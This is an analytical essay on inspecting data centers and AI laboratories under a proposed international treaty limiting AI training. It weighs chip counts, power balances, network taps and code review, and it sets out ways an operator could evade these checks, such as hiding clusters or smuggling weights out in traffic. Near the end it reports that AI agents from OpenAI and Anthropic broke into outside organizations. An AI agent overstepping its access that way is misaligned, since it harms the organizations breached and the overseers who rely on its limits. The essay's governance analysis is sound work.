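Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI, mostly by controlling the computers it needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. It considers only whether the checks are technically possible, and leaves aside commercial secrets and national sovereignty, the concerns behind managed access.

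Some AI companies want such checks too. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the U.S. government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools.

Accelerator chips, which perform huge numbers of calculations at once, do most of the work in an AI data center. A typical server holds eight of them, and several servers sit in a rack, a metal frame about the size of a wardrobe. During a training run, a large group of chips runs for days or months to adjust a model's weights. These are the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone who copies them has the model. Companies use the same chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

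A treaty that banned training runs above a certain size could borrow the Convention's rules on managed access. In a hypothetical inspection under this treaty, inspectors arrive at a data center with 1,000 racks, each of which should hold 32 chips. They want to check that the operator has declared the right number of chips, that the site has no undeclared cluster (a connected group of chips), and that the chips are not carrying out a banned training run.

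### Counting the chips

To count the chips, inspectors need to look inside the racks and read serial numbers. The operator may want to hide customers' names, its network layout or an unusual cooling system, and it will certainly want to protect the data on the servers. It can do so with familiar measures, such as taping over labels, covering cables, and having its own staff slide out the servers so that inspectors never touch them. The techniques used in chemical inspections suit this task well because a chip count reveals almost nothing about what the chips are calculating.

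Inspectors can also check a random sample of the racks. Two people who need ten minutes per rack would take about 167 hours to check all 1,000, but ten hours to check 60. If 50 racks are misdeclared, the formula for bunkers and zones gives inspectors who check 60 about a 96% chance of opening at least one of those 50. The chance falls to 71% if 20 are misdeclared, 46% if ten are, and 6% if only one is.

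Whether a 6% chance is acceptable depends on how many chips the treaty allows an operator to leave unmonitored. If each misdeclared rack holds 32 extra chips, fifty racks would hide 1,600 chips and one would hide 32. Koopmanschap and Barten list a proposal to require monitoring of any group of chips with the computing power of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. Even one misdeclared rack would hold twice that, and inspectors would have to open 900 racks to have a 90% chance of finding it.

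A data center operator could give inspectors access more easily than a nuclear weapons plant could. British officials limited the number of zones inspectors entered because each zone contained secrets, but a data center operator would lose little by opening one more rack. Five pairs of inspectors could count the whole site in about 33 hours. Sampling would mainly save time, so inspectors could start with 60 racks and count the rest if they found a discrepancy.

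Inspectors would still have to prevent staff from moving servers between racks during the count. Recording serial numbers and sealing each rack once it is counted would help. An operator may also have sent some of its declared chips to a secret site and filled the gaps with empty cases. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) see the main purpose of counts and cameras as making sure that declared chips stay in their data centers.

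Many chips can produce a digital proof that they are genuine, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, so a government that extracted the key could fake the proof. Inspectors could add a cruder test by giving some of the chips in their sample a calculation that an empty case or an older processor could not finish in time.

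Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable," but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras could watch the racks between visits, but a challenge inspection team leaves after a few days, so the cameras would need a separate standing agreement.

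### Looking for an undeclared cluster

Inspectors searching for an undeclared cluster need access to every space with enough electricity and cooling to run one. The operator may have good reasons to restrict this access, for example if a government agency rents a hall for classified work. Looking in from the doorway would be of little use, because racks used for weather forecasting can look the same as racks used for training AI models.

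Inspectors would also find covers harder to accept at a data center. In a chemical inspection, a host can argue that a covered object is too small to contain a shell or a stockpile. But sixteen accelerators fit in two servers, which take up about as much room as a washing machine, and a covered rack could hold many more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container whose cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning. Such a container might attract attention in an empty field, but it would be harder to notice at a data center, where many other boxes have power cables.

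Power draw is a better test of what is under a cover than size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip, so a covered object that draws 500 watts is unlikely to be running sixteen H100s. Inspectors could measure the draw with a clamp around the power cable, without lifting the cover. However, the operator may have switched the chips off for the visit. To rule that out, the operator would have to lift a corner of the cover that the inspectors choose, or at least let them seal the object and come back.

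Inspectors could draw up a power balance for the whole site, much as chemical inspectors compare the ingredients a plant buys with the products it ships. If the site draws 40 megawatts, and the declared chips and their cooling account for 39, the remaining megawatt could run about 1,000 undeclared chips. The gap could also come from a hot week or inaccurate meters, since a 2% metering error would equal the power used by about 800 chips. The power company's records would be more convincing than the operator's, but they would miss electricity generated on site.

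A power balance can therefore reveal a large hidden cluster but not a small one. The methods a government might use to choose which site to name in its request have the same limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find facilities with 10,000 or more H100s if the owner has not tried to hide them, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. A facility with 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling used in hospitals and supermarkets. In the one study behind the 10,000 figure, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that suspected a small cluster would probably need a whistleblower or a sales record.

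Even a thorough search can clear only the site inspected. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one training run over a network. Inspectors might then visit a site that looked too small to break the treaty and correctly report that they had found nothing hidden there. To detect the shared run, they would need to know where the country's other chips were, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far have no traceable owner.

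### What logging off hides

The third claim is about what the chips have been computing. To check it, inspectors would want to know which programs ran, on how many chips and for how long, and whether those programs were training a model or only using one. An operator has strong reasons to protect this information because it could expose its training methods, its customers' conversations and the model's weights.

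The measures in paragraph 48 work badly at AI data centers. Inspectors at a chemical plant that has switched off its displays can still see the reactors, follow the pipes and take a sample, but at a data center that has logged off its computers, they can tell little more than that the racks are warm. What a chip was used for is recorded only as data, in job logs, saved copies of the weights and network traffic. An operator that hid all of this would be withholding nearly all the evidence for or against the accusation, and would owe the inspectors a great deal in return.

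Delays before inspectors enter also help a cheating operator. Chemical production can leave residues in a valve for months, but an operator can overwrite a chip's memory in minutes. The operator could stop a banned run before the inspectors entered, copy the unfinished weights to a portable drive and continue the run elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart describe a partial solution called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of how it has used its chips, proves that most of the entries are correct, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour) are too few for a violation. The number of chip-hours in a violation depends on the treaty's limit:

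chip-hours needed = limit on total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × 3,600)

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table applies three of these limits to the site with 32,000 chips, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Limit on a training run | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Time if the whole site takes part |
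|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.7 million | 22 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 7 million | 9 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 694 million | 2.5 years |

The site has about 23 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. With a limit of 10²⁷, the operator could leave the whole month unexplained and the inspectors would still know that the site had not reached the limit on its own that month. With a limit of 10²⁴, the operator would have to account for about 97% of the month's chip-hours, because a banned run could take as little as 3% of them. The site could complete such a run while the inspectors were waiting to enter. A lower limit would cover smaller training runs, but the operator would have to open far more of its records.

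Physically limiting the connections between chips could reduce the amount of data inspectors need. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than it takes to send answers to users. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading the data passing through them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology.

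The restriction would not reveal what the chips did before the operator installed it, and someone would have to watch the cables afterwards. It also would not prevent every violation, because 128 chips running at the speed assumed in the table could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months.

### Rechecking a sample in private

More ambitious proposals would let inspectors check the computations themselves without reading the operator's data. They rely on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash. An operator can therefore give inspectors a file's hash without revealing the file, but cannot later change the file unnoticed.

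*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Taps on these cables would copy the traffic, hash it and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would keep the original data and receive a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so that it could check for leaks.

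Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The operator would have to supply the corresponding data to a closed facility, which would check that the data matched the hashes and rerun the computations on the declared model. The inspectors would learn whether the results agreed, but not what the model or its users had written.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. On average, the sample would contain about three false records (3,200 × 0.1%), just as a sample of 60 racks would contain three of the 50 misdeclared ones (60 × 5%). Random selection could work much better for data than for buildings, because 3,200 private checks might reveal almost nothing, while opening 3,200 rooms would leave the host with few secrets.

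The main drawback for a challenge inspection is that the taps must be installed before the disputed computation runs. At a declared data center, a standing agreement like those covering some declared chemical sites could include them. At an undeclared cluster, inspectors would find no hashes and would have to rely on whatever logs the operator chose to show them.

Taps at the boundary also don't stop a banned run inside the data center. They are meant to make it hard to get the results out, though a determined operator might still manage it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case in which 200,000 chips hide a tiny amount of information in every word fragment they send to users, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly reproducing the model's output would expose most of the hidden information, and further taps on the links between chips could help detect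 the run itself.

The scheme fails entirely if the operator has an untapped second connection, such as a hidden cable or radio. People would still have to guard the building and trace the wiring, so the older problems of access would return. For example, if the operator refused to open a cable duct, every hash would be in doubt.

The two sides would also have to agree on who runs the closed facility. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center that both governments have verified, along with special-purpose hardware in the ordinary data centers. They think governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call the shared computing infrastructure "a tall order."

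In the June 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya instead proposes keeping all confidential data at the monitored site. The operator and the inspectors would each supply a computer they trust, then run the same check on both and compare the results. Chemical inspectors face a similar choice between analyzing a sample on site, where the host can watch, and sending it to an outside laboratory with better equipment.

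A mismatch could come from a software error or a hardware fault rather than cheating. Even an honest repeat of the same computation can give slightly different results, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Cankaya recommends that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more, to follow until they find the cause. An operator that accepted private checks to protect its data might therefore have to expose some of it after a false alarm. If it refused, the inspectors would be in much the same position as a chemical inspection team denied entry to a room.

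### Hardware that could replace access

Some proposals would move the check closer to the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each accelerator and compares the contents of the accelerator's memory with the declared job. A casing around both would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also warned that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

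Newer accelerators already offer confidential computing. A protected part of the chip runs a program that even the machine's owner can't read, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from several organizations. This is encouraging for audits between willing partners, who have little reason to attack the hardware.

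A hostile government would be a harder case. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that confidential computing offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and does not usually suit the largest models. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cankaya would not rely on any chip that the inspecting side had not made itself, even after an inspection.

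The workshop report also covers zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Producing such a proof has typically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the computation itself. Researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and according to the report, real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Power sensors are simpler and reveal less, but give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing.

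Memory wipes would suit a challenge inspection better than most of these methods, because they do not need earlier records. The inspectors give the operator enough random numbers to fill a machine's memory and later ask for them back. If the operator can return them all, it has had no room to keep anything else there. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports practical difficulties in experiments on a tray of Nvidia H200 chips. A small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe. A successful wipe also shows only that the weights are no longer in that machine, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody had copied them elsewhere beforehand.

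If all these methods leave too much doubt, the operator could switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this whenever the available checks could not give enough assurance that the chips were being used within the rules. Inspectors would then verify that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one place.

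The Convention has no equivalent of the shutdown rule. A chemical host that has made every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion can keep a room closed and carry on working inside. The shutdown rule would give an honest operator a strong reason to offer better evidence, but a false accusation could become very expensive for a company whose customers depended on the chips. Inspectors also could not tell from a shutdown whether the operator had already completed a banned run.

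### Tests on working chips

Researchers have begun to test parts of these systems. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with repeated computations, but has not reported results. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that suppliers already sell much of the equipment, and that the German stock exchange uses similar taps. The complete device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data center still needs testing. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable there carries 100 billion. They note that other researchers have built devices that remove hidden messages from traffic at that speed.

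Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test at a government-funded research institute. The company is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each while the institute continues to use them. The equipment should confirm where the servers are, whether they are running the declared jobs and which model they have loaded. A separate team from the institute will try to defeat it with false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid will not see the attack plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the equipment fails.

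This addresses a weakness of the early chemical trials, in which nobody seems to have tried to hide a violation. But even equipment that met Lucid's targets would be far from able to support a strict treaty. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. At the site with 32,000 chips, 10% of a month's work is 2.3 million chip-hours, more than three times what a training run of 10²⁴ operations would need.

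Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid also cites an assessment by Amodo that rates work on physical security, audits and the secure installation of taps as "not on track."

Both companies are testing instruments, but neither describes a trial in which inspectors have to negotiate with an operator over a covered rack or a withheld log. The British and West German trials did test this part of managed access.

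## Inspecting AI laboratories and setting the terms of access

Most of the evidence in an AI laboratory, where researchers decide what to train and how, is in code, experiment logs, plans, messages and the memories of staff. Inspectors could walk through every room and learn very little, because a team designing a banned training method needs the same desks and laptops as a team designing a medical tool.

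*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, would require inspectors to work with such evidence. It limits training runs and restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Suppose a treaty like this is in force, and one state accuses a company with 300 researchers in another state of secretly developing a cheaper way to train general models. The company says it makes only diagnostic software.

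Chemical inspectors can protect a confidential recipe by testing a sample only for listed chemicals. AI inspectors could not rely on a similar list of training methods, because it would omit those that researchers have yet to invent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, points out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, not just detect it.

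The company may also have found a cheaper training method while working on its diagnostic software. That method would be both its most valuable trade secret and the main evidence against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets unrelated to the accusation, which would not help the company.

### Checking records

Inspectors could start by comparing records that different people keep. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors compare a state's declarations with their own findings and with outside sources, such as scientific papers. At an AI laboratory, inspectors could compare the researchers' experiment logs with the data center's bills for computing time.

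Suppose the data center billed the company for 500,000 chip-hours, but the logs account for only 430,000. At the chip speed assumed for the 32,000-chip data center, the missing 70,000 would be enough for about ten training runs of 10²² operations, the size above which the draft treaty requires approval. Crashed jobs could also explain the gap, but the company should then have error messages from those jobs.

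This comparison reveals little beyond dates and totals, but it could miss research that needs little computing. The draft treaty allows runs below 10²² operations without oversight, and researchers could test a new method on many small models.

Plans and internal reports reveal more about the purpose of an experiment, but also about future products. Inspectors would have to judge the arguments in these documents as well as the facts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR considered a survey on how people used the company's models weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. A review like this can show that a laboratory's argument for compliance is poor, but that would not prove a violation.

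### Interviewing researchers

Researchers can explain why they ran an experiment, which a log may not record. If 20 of the company's 300 researchers work on the secret project and inspectors interview 30 people at random, they have about an 89% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. But if each of the 20 has only a 10% chance of admitting to the project when interviewed, the chance that inspectors hear about it falls to about 18%. Inspectors would do better to ask people separately what they worked on in a particular month, then compare their answers with the logs.

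Interviews are also hard to control. A researcher can give away a method in one sentence, and a foreign government could use the meetings to identify the best staff and try to recruit them. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China question the researcher, whose home state may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. An official in the room could stop questions about unrelated secrets, but could also frighten the researcher into hiding a violation. The draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence whistleblowers and offers them asylum, but many researchers might not want to leave their country.

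Staff may be afraid to speak even when no government is involved. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, researchers need to know before an inspection what they may tell the inspectors.

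### Reading code under supervision

The draft treaty already lets inspectors view training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Before such a run, the treaty's technical body can examine all the code and data, and the host keeps a log of who has viewed what. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. They may not remove data or storage devices.

An approved list of training methods would make new ones stand out, unlike the restricted chemical test, which misses new agents. In a challenge inspection, a search program could flag unfamiliar methods for inspectors to read. However, any ordinary innovation could cause a false alarm and expose more of an honest company's code.

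Barring inspectors from removing data protects a model's weights well, since nobody can memorize a terabyte of numbers, but it does much less to protect a training method, which an expert might be able to write down later from memory. The company could show different parts of the code to different inspectors, but then each might see too little to recognize a violation.

Inspectors would also have more code than they could read. If the company has two million lines of code and an inspector can read 500 an hour, reading all of it would take 4,000 hours. A team of 30 working in shifts, with ten people inspecting at a time, would have 840 hours of reading time in an 84-hour inspection. It could read about a fifth of the code, so it would need to use records or interviews to decide where to look.

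### Deleting and copying evidence before inspectors enter

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may have five days between learning which site inspectors want to see and letting them in. A laboratory with a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could send a one-terabyte model elsewhere in about 13 minutes, and inspectors watching vehicles at the gate would not notice the transfer. Inspectors are also not allowed to search people, so an employee could carry the files out on a drive in a pocket.

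The draft treaty cuts the wait to 24 hours and allows officials to inspect people as well as vehicles leaving the site. This might catch the employee, but it does not prevent the model from being sent over the network, and the same connection could transmit it more than 100 times in 24 hours. The draft's article on challenge inspections does not require the host to preserve its data.

Deleting all the evidence is harder than copying it. An experiment can leave traces in backups, messages, laptops, old versions of the code and the data center's bills. A company that erased the experiment log might forget the bill, which would give inspectors a lead. But a company that planned to cheat from the start could keep the whole project on a few separate machines and wipe or remove them.

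An agreement could reduce these risks in several ways.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to preserve records from notification | Routine deletion | Secret deletion and copying | Extra storage and delays in deleting personal data |
| Immediate entry for two inspectors, who watch staff make a sealed copy | Deletion after they arrive | Deletion before they arrive | Less time for the host to protect unrelated secrets |
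| A limit on outgoing network traffic | Copying of large models | Copying of code | Disruption to research and customer services |
| Continuous records, with hashes held by the inspectorate | Later deletion or alteration of records | Experiments that nobody recorded | Permanent storage and checks at innocent laboratories |

A duty to preserve files is the least demanding remedy. It cannot stop a determined cheat, but it makes deletion itself a violation. The duty has to start early to be useful. If it starts only when the requesting state names the site, a government that heard about the request sooner could already have warned the laboratory. But if it starts with the request, every laboratory in the country might have to stop deleting files until the site is named.

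Immediate entry has a precedent in the later rules for sensitive sites in Iraq. At a laboratory, the two inspectors would not read anything. The sealed copy could stay on site under two digital keys, one held by the host and one by the inspectors, so that neither side could open it alone. The copy would still be an attractive target for thieves.

A limit on network speed works only for large files. At 10 million bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to send, but a gigabyte of code would take about 13 minutes. The limit might therefore stop someone from sending a banned model out of the building, but not from sending the method for making it.

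Continuous records offer the best protection because they do not depend on how quickly inspectors arrive. The laboratory could send the inspectorate a hash of its logs every day, so that inspectors could detect any later change. Saved models take more space than logs. Saving a one-terabyte model every hour for 90 days would require 2,160 terabytes, compared with 90 terabytes for saving it once a day. The laboratory could send hashes of the hourly copies but keep only the daily ones. Hashes cannot show that a record was accurate when the laboratory made it, so inspectors would still need to compare it with other records.

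### Who can trigger an inspection

Under the draft treaty, any member may request an inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's own Executive Council votes to stop it. If the aim is to reassure the two countries about each other, the draft's veto removes much of the value of inspections.

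An agreement could deny the accused state a vote on the inspection. The United States and China could then inspect each other without consent, up to the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Both would probably find that hard to accept, but it would give each a real check on the other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. They expect governments to avoid accusing a state with a powerful protector. This trigger suits data centers better than laboratories, because a large training run uses a lot of power, while planning a new method uses almost none.

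Automatic triggers would also cause false alarms. If the inspectorate monitored 500 sites and each produced one false alarm every 100 months, there would be about 60 a year. An alarm should therefore lead first to a question and a remote check. The draft gives a state five days to answer, and the evidence may be gone by then, so the duty to preserve records should begin when the question is asked.

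The best leads on laboratories may come from whistleblowers or public sources. Krawec proposes a public database of research papers, patents, company announcements and chip shipments, which independent researchers could build without government permission. It might show, for example, that a productive research group had suddenly stopped publishing. That could mean the group had begun secret work, or that its members had changed jobs.

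### Who inspects and who may watch

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre brought researchers together to study past treaties. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used data on 99 verification arrangements from 1959 to 2015 in *Who Watches?*. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states, the parties inspected each other. International bodies were responsible for almost half of the arrangements in treaties with more than two members, and for nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections.

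These figures suggest that governments prefer neutral inspectors for serious accusations. But the sample of 13 is small, and the figures record only what treaties provided for, without measuring how well it worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, partly because an accused state would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

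An inspectorate for AI laboratories could struggle to hire experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper, but those engineers would then be inspecting their employers' competitors.

The draft treaty requires both the accused state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. This lets the accused state reject a spy, but also an expert who might recognize a violation. The draft also provides for lists of inspectors approved in advance, which would make last-minute objections harder.

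The draft does not mention an observer from the requesting state. But its technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, including inspection results. Inspectors must report only what is relevant to the treaty, so they would have to leave unrelated secrets out of their reports. Any secret they included by mistake would reach a rival government.

A safer arrangement would let a rival's observer attend briefings and confirm that inspectors got access to the people and files they asked for, but not read code or sit in on interviews. The technical body would keep the detailed findings. The United States and China might reject this if, as the draft assumes, each wants to do its own analysis.

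### Which secrets a laboratory may protect

Some of a laboratory's material rarely bears on what it is researching. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic gives METR staff broad access but withholds customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture, or basic design, of its models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because METR also works with other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

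A treaty could safely adopt the first two exceptions, but not the third, because a banned improvement might be a new architecture. It could instead let only one or two inspectors see such details and bar them from working for a competitor for a few years. That would protect the company better than a promise of secrecy alone, but it would make inspectors even harder to recruit.

### Making inspections routine

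Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone unused partly because requesting one is a serious accusation. An AI agreement could require a few random visits to major laboratories every year, so that a visit did not imply suspicion. The draft treaty sets a maximum number of challenge inspections but no minimum. It suggests placing American and Chinese auditors permanently in high-risk organizations, where they could ask about a small discrepancy before it became a diplomatic crisis. However, permanent auditors would have much longer than visiting inspectors to learn a company's secrets.

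### How intrusive inspections should be

The strongest reason for intrusive inspections is that other methods would miss small projects. The draft treaty warns that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI, and that satellites would be unlikely to detect this work. Harack and colleagues find that a state cannot reliably learn in detail what another state is computing without that state's cooperation. If each side suspects the other of secret research, both may decide to cheat.

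Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, since a state may have to make itself less secure to show that it is complying. In an AI laboratory, inspections could even spread the research the treaty is meant to stop. Inspectors who discover a banned training method also learn how it works, and a rival government could then learn it from their report.

Under the draft, a state may also sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort if it has credible evidence that someone there is trying to build superintelligence. So even a complying government would have good reason not to show a rival's officials the layout of its laboratories.

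Intrusive access is easier to justify when inspectors have a specific discrepancy to resolve, such as the missing 70,000 chip-hours. They can then ask for the relevant logs and interview the people who ran the jobs. Letting them search all of a company's code for an unknown idea would expose far more secrets, with little chance of finding a small project. A treaty would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers to detect small projects.

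### Access in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of access now in use. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered security and outside evaluation, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

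The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organizations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a news report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents had occurred.

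If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under the implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the request may also cover internal access, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on companies' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict or recall a model.

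These powers may not cover the laboratory in the example. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to a secret training method it had tested only internally. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

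AI companies have also admitted outside evaluators voluntarily. In September 2026, six companies pledged in a White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were working inside the company with access close to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can remove information in a few agreed categories. METR may publicly challenge the removals without revealing the removed information, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

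OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of OpenAI's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

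Working 40 hours a week for four months, these six evaluators would have about 4,100 hours, nearly five times the total for the 30 challenge inspectors in the earlier calculation. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

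Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another concern. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

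The biggest difference between an international right of inspection and current arrangements would be who could refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms, and the European Commission can act only against providers covered by EU law. Neither arrangement lets one government check a laboratory that another government is hiding. The EU is seeking a global AI pact, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, but neither has yet created a right to inspect another country's laboratories.
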